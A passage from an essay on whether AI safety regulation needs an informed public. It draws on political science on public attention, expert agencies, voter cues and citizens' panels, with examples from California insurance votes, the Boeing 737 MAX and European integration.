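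Some of Abiri's evidence suggests that people may accept rules without understanding them. He cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), in which respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when it had the outward form of law, without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri thinks that legitimacy based on form alone is fragile, especially in democracies, and warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which organizations publish rules that constrain nobody. He concedes that disclosure can lower trust if it exposes problems and offers no way to fix them. His claim that durable policy depends on public recognition rests on general research about why people accept authority. The claim is plausible for AI safety laws, but he doesn't test it on any.

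### Quiet politics

Public attention may matter more for keeping a rule than for justifying it. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Culpepper (2010) concludes in *Business Power and Democratic Politics* that the more the public cares about an issue, the less disproportionate influence business organizations have over its rules.

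*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) argues that business wins when the public is not paying attention because managers can lobby better than anyone else and legislators defer to them. Campaign donations matter less. Few voters follow takeover law, for example, so a legislator gains little by mastering it, while managers already know it well. Legislators often pass such questions to expert committees, and companies may appoint many of the members. Journalists also rely on business people to explain the issue. Culpepper contrasts takeover law with executive pay, which he calls "noisy" because voters care about it.

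AI now gets a lot of public attention, but the rules about it can still get very little. Most Americans have heard a fair amount about AI, but hardly anyone in the Australian survey had recently heard about their government's plans for it. The definition of a "serious incident" or of an "independent" evaluator may determine whether a safety law has any effect. A handful of companies would closely follow a dispute over either definition, but it's hard to imagine many voters doing so.

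Business can win even when the public is paying attention. Culpepper (2021) describes several Swiss popular votes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*. Business lost on executive pay, but it defeated an inheritance tax after presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized companies. Culpepper also says that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are paying attention. If so, politicians' fear of being noticed could protect a law even while most people ignore it.

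The political scientist Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows six American reforms after they became law. Kelman (2008) describes them as reforms that serve the general public without the support of powerful interest groups, and most AI safety rules fit that description. *Reinventing Reform*, Kamarck's review of the book, recounts how some of the reforms were later weakened or reversed. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates. By 2005 Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed the reform. Congress also reformed farm subsidies in 1996, but crop prices then fell, and substantial subsidies were back by 2002.

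Kamarck concludes that reforms usually erode once attention fades, but other cases in the book count against a simple version of that claim. In 1988 Congress expanded medical benefits for older Americans and charged them higher premiums. Wealthier retirees objected to paying for coverage they already had, and this burst of attention led Congress to repeal the law almost immediately. Airline deregulation, by contrast, has lasted without anyone having to campaign for it. According to Princeton University Press's summary, Patashnik argues that reforms last when they destroy the old arrangement of interests and change the politics around them.

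On this account, AI safety rules could survive public inattention if they created organized supporters. A law requiring outside audits would give auditing firms a financial reason to defend it. A law that only required companies to publish a safety policy would create few defenders, so it would depend more on voters noticing attempts to weaken it.

### The thermostat

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien described in 1995 how public opinion can respond to policy like a thermostat. People ask for more of something when there is less of it than they want, and they stop asking when there is enough:

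R = P* − P

Demand for more regulation (R) is the level people want (P*) minus the level in force (P). If people want a level of 8 and the law provides 5, demand is 3. If the government then quietly cuts the level to 3, demand should rise to 5, and the extra pressure should push politicians to reverse the cut.

But this happens only if people notice. Those who still believe that the level is 5 will have the same demand of 3 as before. If only some people notice the cut, average demand is

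R = 3 + 2s,

where s is the share who notice. If 17% noticed the cut, the same share that knew of any AI rules in the 47-country survey, demand would rise from 3 to 3.34, and a politician looking at polls could easily mistake that for noise.

The thermostat can also fail in the other direction. If people wanted a regulation level of 8 and didn't notice the government raise it from 5 to 7, they would keep asking for 3 more points instead of 1. Some of the steady demand for AI regulation in polls could come from people who haven't heard about existing laws. The polls can't settle this because pollsters usually ask whether there is too little regulation, without measuring how much people want or how much they think there is.

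For the thermostat to work, it may be enough for people to see a credible headline that Congress has weakened an AI safety law. They don't have to understand how a chatbot works or be able to summarize a statute. So the durability argument supports a much weaker requirement than the legitimacy argument does. Someone has to notice the change, there has to be a way to tell the public, and enough people have to care.

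### What happened when governments asked

People who know about a rule also need a way to influence it. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, examined how the US, Australian and Colombian governments asked the public about AI. The US consultation concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the other two covered AI policy more broadly.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
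|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | June 1 to August 4, 2023 | February 20 to March 27, 2024 | January 29 to February 6, 2024 |
| Written responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Responses per million people (approximate) | 19 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Individuals (74%) | Academics (58%) |

None of the governments reached a broad section of the public. Even the individuals who responded in the US were probably unusual, since few people look for AI policy questions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders with a stake in the dispute over open models. Australia did the most to reach people, with roundtables and an online town hall that drew 345 participants. The Robodebt scandal, in which an automated program unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients, may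 also have made Australians more willing to take part.

The information people received was often hard to use. The US government provided background and definitions, but asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the announcement, and one respondent reported trouble finding it. Australia published a discussion paper and further reading, but these assumed some familiarity with AI governance.

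Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that the comments changed policy. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, with the draft's structure and content intact, although the ministry told the researchers it had incorporated relevant contributions. The US report did not show how comments had influenced it. Australia's government published a response that linked particular concerns to planned actions, and it set up a temporary group of expert advisers, which was one of those actions. The researchers still judged that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, though an advisory group is a small result.

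The study supports the complaint that governments consult the public without seriously trying to inform it. But Aaronson and Moreno did not compare these consultations with a well-publicized one, so they cannot show whether better information would have changed the outcome. Their findings also suggest that informing people is not enough. In Colombia, the ministry published its final version within a week, which left little time to consider even well-informed comments. People who learn about AI policy and then find that their comments make no difference may well trust the government less.

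### Would this condemn almost all regulation?

Most people know very little about the rules for aircraft maintenance, food additives or bank capital. If regulation is legitimate only when the public understands it, hardly any modern regulation is legitimate, and AI is not a special case. Several of Lafont's critics make a version of this objection. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, argues that full endorsement of every law by everyone is unattainable, and that people can reasonably rely on others in many ways without deferring blindly. Linares (2023), in *Democracia sin atajos*, says that Lafont's ideal demands too much thought from ordinary citizens and overlooks the benefits of deferring to people who know more. Thomas Christiano, in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, points out that the division of labor in modern society often leaves citizens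 ignorant of politics.

Lafont replies that she rejects only blind deference and accepts everything between that and full endorsement. Airline passengers may know nothing about metal fatigue, but they have good reason to think that safety regulators also want to prevent crashes. Crashes are public, so passengers also find out if the regulators are failing. AI rules do not yet have that kind of record. AI regulators also have to make trade-offs that people disagree about, such as whether companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety or only slow down. Outsiders may be unable to see a failure until it is too late.

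This reply allows ordinary regulation to count as legitimate, but it weakens the claim that AI safety rules need an informed public. If well-founded trust can replace knowledge in aviation, it could do so for AI once regulators had built a track record and their priorities were clear. The case for an informed public would then be strongest now, while governments are still deciding how much risk to allow, and weaker for technical standards that serve a goal the public has already accepted.

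### Panic and partisanship

Attention can also make policy worse. After an accident, the level of regulation people want might jump from 8 to 10, and lawmakers might pass a law at that level. If the public calmed down and wanted 6 a year later, demand would be 6 − 10 = −4, and the law would face strong pressure for repeal. Partisanship could do similar damage. If the level in force is 5 and everyone wants 8, demand is 3. If the parties then take opposite sides, and half of the public wants 10 while the other half wants 4, average demand falls only to 2, but half of the country now wants less regulation than it has.

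Culpepper takes this danger seriously. He describes populist politics as high in volume and low in content, and he thinks public attention restrains business only when people get the same news. If one channel tells its audience that a bill protects children and another says it hands the industry to China, more coverage may only divide people further.

Supporters of an informed public can reply that keeping an issue quiet isn't neutral, because companies keep lobbying after everyone else has stopped paying attention. They can also argue that an accident will bring attention sooner or later, and that people will react more sensibly if they already know the rules and their purpose. Culpepper himself concludes that people living in separate versions of reality threaten democracy more than a loud argument that everyone shares. But the reply about accidents assumes that better-informed people will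 panic less and follow their parties less closely. Dewey and Lafont give reasons to hope so, but neither measured it.

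## The view that accountable experts are enough

People who doubt that the public will ever be well informed about AI may prefer a form of government in which specialists write the rules and answer to politicians and courts. Voters would only have to judge the people in charge.

### Insiders and outsiders

Walter Lippmann, the journalist Dewey was answering, made the classic case for this view. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he said that he spent most of his time watching public affairs and still could not form an opinion worth expressing on every public question, as democratic theory expected of him. He had never met anyone who could, including presidents and professors. He didn't expect education to help much, because new problems appear faster than teachers can master them.

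Lippmann divided people into insiders and outsiders on each issue, and everyone is an outsider on most issues. An AI engineer, for example, is an insider on AI but an outsider on farm subsidies. Lippmann thought insiders should decide each issue because they are in a position to understand the problem and act on it, but he did not think that a superior class should rule. Outsiders can support the party in office when things go well, and the opposition when they go badly.

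In a crisis, outsiders also need simple signs of which side deserves their support. Lippmann's earlier book *Public Opinion* (1922) imagines a dispute over steelworkers' wages in which the head of the company says higher wages would ruin it but refuses to show the accounts to the chairman of the hearing. People who know nothing about steel can draw a conclusion from his refusal. *The Phantom Public* turns this into a general test of which side is least willing to submit its claims to an inquiry and accept the result. An AI company that called its model safe but refused outside testing would fail, and voters could see this without knowing how such testing works. The test doesn't help voters choose between companies that all agree to an inquiry, and Lippmann admitted that a sincere person can be wrong.

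Lippmann suggested asking whether a new rule includes a way to settle what it means, whether people can amend it by consent, and whether they get notice before it changes. A safety law covering models above a computing-power threshold would do well on these tests if it also set up a public procedure for revising the threshold. When no such test works, Lippmann advised the public to stay neutral.

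Lippmann's theory has a serious weakness when applied to AI. He assumed that the public would not notice a problem much before it became a crisis. That may be tolerable for strikes, but AI safety rules are supposed to prevent the crisis, and preventing it would depend entirely on insiders. Lippmann also thought that the parties directly involved usually reach the best settlement. In AI, those parties are mostly companies and their customers, while many of the people at risk are bystanders.

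### Rational ignorance

The economist Anthony Downs explained why most voters will not do the reading. A single vote almost never decides an election, so, as he argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), a voter gets the same government whether or not she is well informed. Suppose that the better AI policy would be worth $10,000 to her, and that she has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote. Knowing which party offers that policy is then worth at most

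$10,000 × 1/10,000,000 = $0.001,

or a tenth of a cent. It would be rational for her to remain ignorant.

This calculation assumes that she cares only about herself. If the policy were worth $10 to each of 300 million people, and she cared about them all as much as herself, the same chance would be worth $300 to her, enough to justify a few evenings of reading. Preventing an AI disaster would benefit nearly everyone, so a sufficiently public-spirited voter has a reason to study AI policy. But the surveys of what people know about it suggest that few voters think this way.

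Downs helps explain why public ignorance persists, but he thought it was harmful. He concluded that when everyone skimps on information, the election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed." He also argued in *Economic Theory of Political Action* that ignorance gives extra influence to people who can afford to supply information. They present only the facts that help their side, and a government that wants votes has to take them seriously because they may have persuaded others. AI companies could gain influence this way, since they can afford to supply a great deal of information.

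### Independent regulators

If most voters aren't watching the experts, someone else has to hold them accountable. In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone discusses regulators that operate at arm's length from elected politicians. He argues that governments should address doubts about these agencies' legitimacy by making them more accountable, not less independent.

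Majone argues for independence mainly because it makes promises credible. Politicians hold office for a limited time and cannot bind their successors, so they have little reason to pursue policies whose benefits come only after the next election. He gives the example of countries that agree to fine polluters. Each government is tempted to be lenient with its own firms, and the others may be unable to tell. A common authority can monitor compliance better. Countries that agreed to test advanced AI models would face the same temptation with their own developers.

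The argument that expert governance can last rests on law and doesn't depend on what the public knows. President Trump was able to revoke Biden's AI order on his own because it was an executive order. Abolishing an agency created by Congress would normally take another act of Congress, although a hostile government could still cut the agency's funding or staff.

Majone, in *The Rise of the Regulatory State in Europe*, says that substantive and procedural controls, especially review by courts, can keep regulators accountable. A substantive control might be a law that sets the agency's goal, and a procedural one might be a duty to publish its reasons. The political scientist Mark Thatcher, in *The third force?*, studied four European countries between 1990 and 2001 and found that politicians kept many formal controls over regulators but did not use them to appoint party politicians. This finding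 is reassuring about regulators' independence but less informative about their accountability, since it is hard to tell whether an unused power deters bad behavior or has no effect.

Majone also argued in *Regulating Europe* (1996) that democracies can justify handing power to independent agencies only on questions of efficiency, where a good solution can leave everyone better off. He thought elected politicians should decide who gains at whose expense.

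### Aircraft certification

Few passengers could explain how an airliner gets its safety certificate, but they mostly just need to know whether planes are crashing. In the United States, Congress sets the powers and budget of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA publishes its standards and normally invites comments before changing them, and manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions read them closely. Courts can review the FAA's decisions, and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can publicly criticize the FAA.

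The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this system can fail. The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. The MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual, and later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about it. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

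Other institutions then corrected the failure. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did. Congress investigated and, in December 2020, passed a law giving the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. Passengers didn't need to understand the software for any of this to happen, but it took two highly visible crashes and foreign regulators willing to act on their own judgement. AI regulators may get no such warning before a much larger disaster. They also depend on companies for expertise, probably more than the FAA does, because aviation has had decades to train engineers who don't work for manufacturers.

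### Voting with little information

Leaving AI safety to accountable experts still requires voters to choose sensibly between politicians. Political scientists have studied how people with little knowledge do this, and one way is to use cues, such as who supports a proposal.

In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival insurance measures. The poll results below come from *Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, which the Los Angeles Times published before the election.

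| Measure | Sponsor | Yes | No | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| Proposition 101 | A state legislator and an insurance executive | 11% | 70% | 19% |
| Proposition 103 | The consumer advocate Ralph Nader | 50% | 34% | 16% |
| Proposition 104 | The insurance industry | 28% | 55% | 17% |
| Proposition 106 | The insurance industry | 37% | 45% | 18% |

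*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia 1994) surveyed California voters to find out whether cues had helped them vote on complicated insurance measures, on a ballot with 29 propositions. The survey tested whether voters knew which measures would introduce particular policies, such as discounts for good drivers, and where the insurance industry stood on each measure. Lupia then compared the votes of people who knew the facts, people who knew only the industry's position, and people who knew neither.

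On Proposition 103, people who did badly on the facts but knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed people who also knew it, with support differing by less than 1 percentage point. Support among people who knew neither differed from that of the well-informed group by 49 points. On the other four measures, badly informed voters who knew the industry's position were within about 2 points of the well informed, while those who didn't know it differed by 8 to 35 points.

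Lupia's measure of knowledge exaggerated the result somewhat. It gave people credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so someone could get a high score by guessing. If people instead gain a point for each right answer and lose one for each wrong one, the two differences on Proposition 103 become about 3 and 36 points. Knowing the industry's position still seems to have made a large difference, although people who knew it may also have differed from other voters in ways the survey didn't measure.

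Proposition 103 passed and the other four failed. The insurers' $60 million campaign was the most expensive in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103*. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group founded by Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote the measure, puts its own side's spending at $2.9 million and says that the insurers' advertising backfired because it attracted so much attention. This account flatters the winners, but it fits Lupia's results, because the advertising may have helped people learn which side the industry was on. The Los Angeles Times also reported that the advertising had convinced many people outside the Los Angeles area that the measure might raise their premiums, as the insurers intended.

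Voting like a well-informed person isn't necessarily the same as voting for what you want. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, tested this with a 2008 exit poll of 1,002 San Diego voters on Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get at least half of their energy from renewable sources by 2025. As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the utilities opposed the measure voted like people who knew the basic facts. But most people in every group, including uninformed voters, voted in line with their own stated views on energy, and the two informed groups were no better at it than the uninformed.

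This could mean that voters need even less information than Lupia thought. It could also mean that the survey's questions missed the knowledge that mattered, since, as Burnett and colleagues acknowledge, a supporter of renewable energy can have good reasons to reject a badly written law. Many supporters did vote no. The researchers think that some voters reject complicated measures as a precaution, and voters could reject an AI safety law on the ballot for the same reason.

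### When errors cancel out

Another argument is that ignorance matters little because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 5% of voters are informed and all support candidate A, while the other 95% effectively flip coins. A gets the informed 5% plus half of the rest:

5% + 0.5 × 95% = 52.5%

A wins, as if only the informed had voted. In an electorate of a million, chance in the coin flips would typically shift the result by about 0.05 percentage points.

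But the mistakes have to be random. If the uninformed lean 53 to 47 against A, then A gets

5% + 0.47 × 95% = 49.65%

and loses. In general, if a share k of voters is informed and the rest lean against A by b (here 0.03, because 47% is 3 points below half), A wins only if

b < k / (2(1 − k)).

If 5% of voters are informed, A can still win when the others have a lean against it of up to about 2.6 points. If 20% are informed, A can win against a lean of up to 12.5 points. So a modest increase in informed voters can protect against a much larger shared mistake.

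People often make the same mistakes about AI. On one question in the chatbot quiz described earlier, 45% of Americans chose the same wrong answer. A company's advertising could also lead many people to make the same mistake about a safety law.

Larry Bartels tested both arguments in "Uninformed Votes" (1996), using surveys from the six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He used the choices of well-informed people with similar social backgrounds to estimate how each voter would have voted if fully informed. He later wrote in *How smart is the American voter?* that people's actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. On average, an individual voter's chance of supporting a candidate differed from the fully informed estimate by about ten percentage points. Many of these differences canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still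 did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with fully informed voters.

A five-point error would decide many elections. Bartels's estimate assumes that uninformed people, if they learned more, would vote like informed people of the same age, income, race and so on. That may be wrong, because people who choose to follow politics may also want different things from it. Even so, his results make it hard to rely on uninformed voters' errors cancelling out.

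Bartels is also skeptical of cues. The political scientist Samuel Popkin thought it reasonable for Mexican Americans to distrust President Ford after he bit into a tamale without removing the husk during the 1976 campaign. Bartels points out that nobody knows whether this easily noticed cue was a reliable guide to how Ford would treat them.

### Accepting decisions because they seem fair

People may accept a decision they know little about if they think the authority behind it acts fairly. The psychologist Tom Tyler made the best-known case for this in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police, the courts and their own behavior, and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law, and their views of legitimacy depended heavily on whether the authorities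 had treated people fairly. They cared more about whether officials listened, seemed neutral and showed respect than about getting the outcome they wanted.

If this applies to AI, a regulator could win acceptance by holding open hearings and explaining its decisions, even if few people followed the details. But many of Tyler's respondents had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Hardly anyone will deal with an AI safety regulator, so most people would have to rely on news reports to judge whether its procedures were fair. Disputes over where to put nuclear waste are a closer test, because the people affected did face decisions about a dangerous technology.

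Tyler's claim also concerns only perceived legitimacy. A captured regulator that listened politely to everyone could have plenty of that.

### Are there reliable cues on AI?

In *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia (1991) combined a mathematical model with surveys and experiments and found that voters don't need full information when they can see which side credible people or groups take. Without such cues, rational voters can choose the outcome they like least, and wealthy interests can exploit this. The voters Lupia studied had an unusually good cue, because they knew that insurers and drivers had opposing interests in the price of insurance.

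Suppose that insurers oppose 90% of the measures that would help drivers and 10% of those that would hurt them. A voter who thinks a measure equally likely to help or hurt, and then learns that insurers oppose it, can be 90% confident that it would help. But suppose an AI company would support 60% of effective safety bills, because they would also restrain its less careful rivals, and 60% of useless ones, because they would cost it nothing. The voter then can't learn anything about whether a bill is effective from the company's support. These numbers are invented, but support from real companies is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that a safety law is sensible, that it is weak, or that it will keep out competitors.

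Other cues are not much better. Some critics of AI companies worry most about catastrophe and others about harms such as fraud and job losses, so they may disagree about the same bill. Governments want safe AI but also want their own companies to win. Downs thought voters could save time by comparing parties' general ideologies, which parties cannot change suddenly without looking unreliable. But on AI, many Americans trust neither party, and they saw less difference between the candidates on AI regulation in 2024 than on other issues.

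The most knowledgeable people often work for AI companies and may own shares in them. They may also be unable to reveal what they know. If a company keeps its best models internal, outside experts can disagree about the risk because none of them has seen the evidence. A voter who follows the majority of independent experts could then be relying on guesses.

Institutions can make cues more trustworthy. Burnett and colleagues list penalties for lying, ways to check claims, and disclosure of how much each side is spending. For AI, that could mean punishing companies that mislead a regulator, letting outsiders test models, and publishing lobbying expenses. Lippmann's test of who refuses an inquiry would also work better if an independent body had the expertise to conduct one. These measures would help people who never read a safety report, but they require legislation. Culpepper's work on business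 power suggests that companies have an advantage in shaping such legislation while the public isn't paying attention.

### Europe's tacit consent

European integration is a warning against treating silence as consent. In *Europe's Would-Be Polity* (1970), the political scientists Leon Lindberg and Stuart Scheingold described a "permissive consensus" in which most people vaguely approved of European cooperation and paid little attention to it, leaving leaders and officials free to pursue it.

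Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks argued in 2009 that this had given way to a "constraining dissensus." Leaders could no longer assume that voters would accept whatever they negotiated. As the European Union took on more powers, European integration became an issue in elections and referendums, where parties could appeal to national identity. Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, and French voters only narrowly approved it. In 2005 the French and the Dutch rejected a proposed European constitution, and in 2016 the British voted to leave the Union.

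European integration began to affect things people cared about, and politicians gave them a reason to oppose it, though most people probably still had not studied the treaties. AI rules could meet similar opposition. The Australians who told a pollster that they expected their AI Safety Institute to be effective had not considered what they would give up for its work. They might feel differently if a safety rule delayed a medical treatment or eliminated jobs in their town.

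The comparison with AI is imperfect. European leaders moved ahead of a passive public, whereas polls show that large majorities already want more AI regulation. Losing the public's tacit consent also made further European integration harder without undoing most of what governments had already agreed. The single market and the euro survived, and the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 kept much of the rejected constitution. An AI safety agency might be less secure, since abolishing it would not require dozens of governments to renegotiate a treaty.

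### The defenders' reply

Defenders of expert government can say that Europe's leaders went beyond what the public had accepted. Majone wrote in 1998 that most European voters wanted far-reaching economic integration but not political union. If so, it was a mistake to treat their acceptance of common market rules as consent to something larger. The lesson would be to keep an agency's task narrow and have elected politicians approve any expansion. Neither step requires the public to understand the agency's work.

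Having several bodies check one another can also answer the worry about expertise. Majone (2000) proposed independent European agencies that would belong to networks of national regulators and international organizations, and thought these networks could meet reasonable demands for accountability. The grounding of the 737 MAX supports this, because regulators abroad did not wait for the FAA. The same arrangement for AI would require at least a few governments to have access to the models and enough staff who understand them. If every regulator relied on the same company's test results, there would be no independent check.

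The objection that AI safety involves choices about values is harder to answer. Majone himself says that experts should not decide who gains at whose expense. A legislature could decide how much risk to accept and leave the tests to specialists, but the two are difficult to separate. An agency that lets a company release a model after 1,000 failed attempts to make it help with a biological attack, instead of 10,000, has accepted more risk, and legislators may never hear about the difference. Defenders could propose that the agency say publicly how much risk its tests leave and that elected politicians approve that level. This would largely answer Lafont's objection, since experts would no longer be settling the question according to their own preferences.

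Even then, the public would need to know who was responsible. Lippmann's voters can punish the party in office for bad results only if they can tell that the results are bad and that the party had the power to prevent them. In the United States, Congress, the president, the states and AI companies share responsibility for AI. After an accident, each could plausibly blame the others, and voters might remove the wrong people from office. A third of Americans aren't sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead.

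## The view that an informed sample can stand in for the public

A government that cannot inform everyone about AI could inform a few hundred people chosen by lot and give weight to what they conclude. Researchers call such a group a mini-public. Its members would know more than most voters. They could decide how much risk to accept, a choice that even defenders of independent regulators hesitate to leave to experts.

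### From the minipopulus to the Deliberative Poll

The political scientist Robert Dahl introduced the idea in 1970 and developed it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), according to *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025). Dahl imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly selected citizens who would spend perhaps a year on one issue and announce their choices. They could hold hearings and commission research, and scholars would advise them. One minipopulus might set the agenda, and others could each take up one issue on it.

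James Fishkin, another political scientist, developed a much shorter version, the weekend-long Deliberative Poll. He argues that political equality, careful deliberation and mass participation are all democratic goals, but that achieving any two tends to undermine the third. Elections give everyone an equal vote, for example, but most voters don't study the issues. Open meetings on AI policy would let anyone take part and discuss it in depth, but would mostly attract people who already cared about it. A random sample can achieve equality and deliberation, but it leaves out nearly everyone.

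### How a panel works and where bias can enter

Organizers start by inviting people at random from a list, such as an electoral register, which may leave out immigrants and non-voters. Most of those invited refuse. Spada and Peixoto found a median acceptance rate of 4% among 343 mini-publics in an OECD database. Organizers usually correct for this by selecting volunteers so that the panel matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education.

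Organizers can't match volunteers to the public on characteristics they haven't measured. Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and 6% of the worried people accept an invitation but only 2% of the others do. Ten thousand invitations would produce 300 worried volunteers and 100 unworried ones, so the pool would be 75% worried before anyone had read a briefing. Matching by age and sex probably wouldn't fix this. Organizers could also ask about AI and match on the answers, but the few unworried volunteers might still be unusual in other ways. A Deliberative Poll has an advantage because its organizers interview the whole sample before inviting anyone, so they can compare the people who come with those who stay at home.

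Small panels can also misrepresent the public. The median mini-public in the OECD database had 40 members. If 60% of the public favored a rule, a perfectly random panel of 40 would still have about a 7% chance of starting with a majority against it. Even careful matching can't make a group that small reflect the country's full makeup. Spada and Peixoto calculate that a panel would need at least 5⁴ × 2 = 1,250 people to include every combination of five age groups, five income groups, five levels of education, five regions and two genders.

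Members then receive briefing materials. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the materials for a Deliberative Poll as "carefully balanced" and publicly available, so outsiders can check them. But people disagree about what balance means on AI. A briefing that gave equal space to catastrophe and to lost innovation would suggest that both deserved equal attention. Even a scrupulous briefing could leave out whatever AI companies had not disclosed about their internal models.

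The members discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and prepare questions for a panel of experts. Organizers assign them to these groups at random, as Brookings' *Informed Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* explains, which stops friends or allies from clustering. A forceful speaker or a careless moderator can still sway a group. In a symposium on mini-publics that Jane Mansbridge introduced, the political scientist Christopher Achen complained that theorists rarely engage with the large body of research on groupthink and other failures of group decision-making.

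The choice of experts can matter as much as the choice of citizens. Equality by Lot's *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016) quotes O'Malley, who helped run an Irish experiment in which all the experts favored keeping the country's electoral system. Members tended to follow experts who agreed with one another, and he thought they had debated the system's flaws too little. Following a consensus is sensible if experts in general share it, but it's a problem if the organizers created that consensus by choosing whom to invite. This could easily happen on AI, where well-qualified people disagree about the size of the risk.

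At the end of a Deliberative Poll, members answer the original questions again and don't have to agree with one another. A citizens' assembly, which usually meets over several days or weekends, writes recommendations and votes on them. Writing recommendations can produce ideas that no pollster had thought of, but it also gives influence to whoever drafts the text. Several handbooks advise requiring about 80% support. Spada and Peixoto describe the reasoning, which is that with so large a margin, even a serious sampling error would probably not reverse the majority. However, this threshold also lets just over a fifth of the members block a proposal.

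### What the public would think, and whom to trust

Fishkin claims that the final answers show what the public would think if it had the same chance to learn about the issue and discuss it. Nobody can check this directly, because the whole public never goes through the process. Spada and Peixoto point out that matching the public's opinions at the start is not enough, since members influence one another once they begin to talk. In simplified form,

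panel's result = informed public's view + selection bias + group effect + sampling error.

The group effect is the part of a panel's result that comes from its chance mix of people and conversations. Averaging the results of several independent panels would reduce it. If it typically moved one panel's result by 8 points, it would typically move the average of four panels by 4. Selection bias would remain, because every panel would draw on the same kind of volunteers. Spada and Peixoto knew of no case in which anyone had combined parallel panels drawn from one large representative sample.

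Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren made a different claim in 2012, that citizens can use a mini-public as a trusted proxy. A voter who chose not to engage with AI policy could vote as the panel recommended. The recommendation would be a cue, like the insurers' opposition in California. Most people chosen by lot do not have an AI company's stake in a safety bill, so she could learn more from their support than from the company's.

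Ballangé (2024) argues, however, that outsiders should trust a panel's recommendations only if its deliberations were open to the public throughout and its members can justify the outcome to people who weren't there. The organizers also have to keep special interests from unduly influencing the members.

### Lafont's objection

Cristina Lafont opposes blind deference to mini-publics for much the same reason she opposes blind deference to experts. In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, Lafont (2017) says that supporters want a panel to be both a mirror of the public and a filter that improves its opinions, but that a panel whose opinions have been filtered no longer mirrors the public. A random sample resembles the public at first. After a weekend of briefings and discussion, its members know things that other people don't and may have changed their minds, which makes them more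 like experts.

Supporters could answer that the whole point is better judgement. Lafont questions why the sample should then be random. Specialists would know more, foreigners might add useful perspectives, and organizers could exclude anyone with a bias, as courts do when they select juries. The same reasoning would count against letting uninformed people vote.

If panels instead deserve trust because their members are "like us", an outsider still can't assume that she would have ended up with the majority, because a good sample of a divided public will itself be divided. She could read the panel's reasons to find out, but then she would be trusting her own judgement. Ballangé's conditions therefore only partly help MacKenzie and Warren's case, since the more outsiders have to check, the less work the panel saves them. Lafont also worries that passive voters could make agreement look broader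 than it is. If their support raised a proposal's vote from 65% to 80%, its opponents would appear to be 20% of voters, though they were 35% of those who had formed a view.

Lafont's argument also concerns durability. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission representing experts and the public oversee criminal sentencing, because politicians can exploit a horrific crime to win support for harsher sentences that do no good. Lafont answers that everyone outside the commission would remain as easy to manipulate as before. She doubts that any politician could bring back the death penalty in a European country, because most people there have already made up their minds about it. Similarly, a panel might endorse an AI testing law after careful study, but a later campaign against the law would target millions of voters who had never heard the panel's reasons.

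### The replies

Fishkin answers that outsiders need not defer blindly, because they can often see why the members changed their minds. His example is a 2011 Deliberative Poll on replacing Japan's state pensions with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% to 29%, he says, because people realized they would bear the investment risk themselves. Anyone can understand that reason without having attended. Some choices about AI are as easy to explain, such as whether to delay a useful model to make it safer, but others are much harder, such as how many attempts at misuse a model must withstand.

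Fishkin also argues that governments have to act on some estimate of public opinion, and that it makes little sense to prefer an ordinary poll to one taken after people have thought about the question. A jury, similarly, gives its verdict after hearing the evidence. The ordinary poll isn't more participatory, since most citizens take part in neither kind. This is a good argument for considering what panels conclude, but it doesn't show that they should make the final decision.

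Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to let everyone deliberate. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which the government would pay people to discuss public issues in groups around the country. Lafont welcomes the idea. It would largely meet her objection, but it abandons the idea that a sample can stand in for the public. It would be expensive, although Fishkin thinks online discussions with automated moderators could cut the cost.

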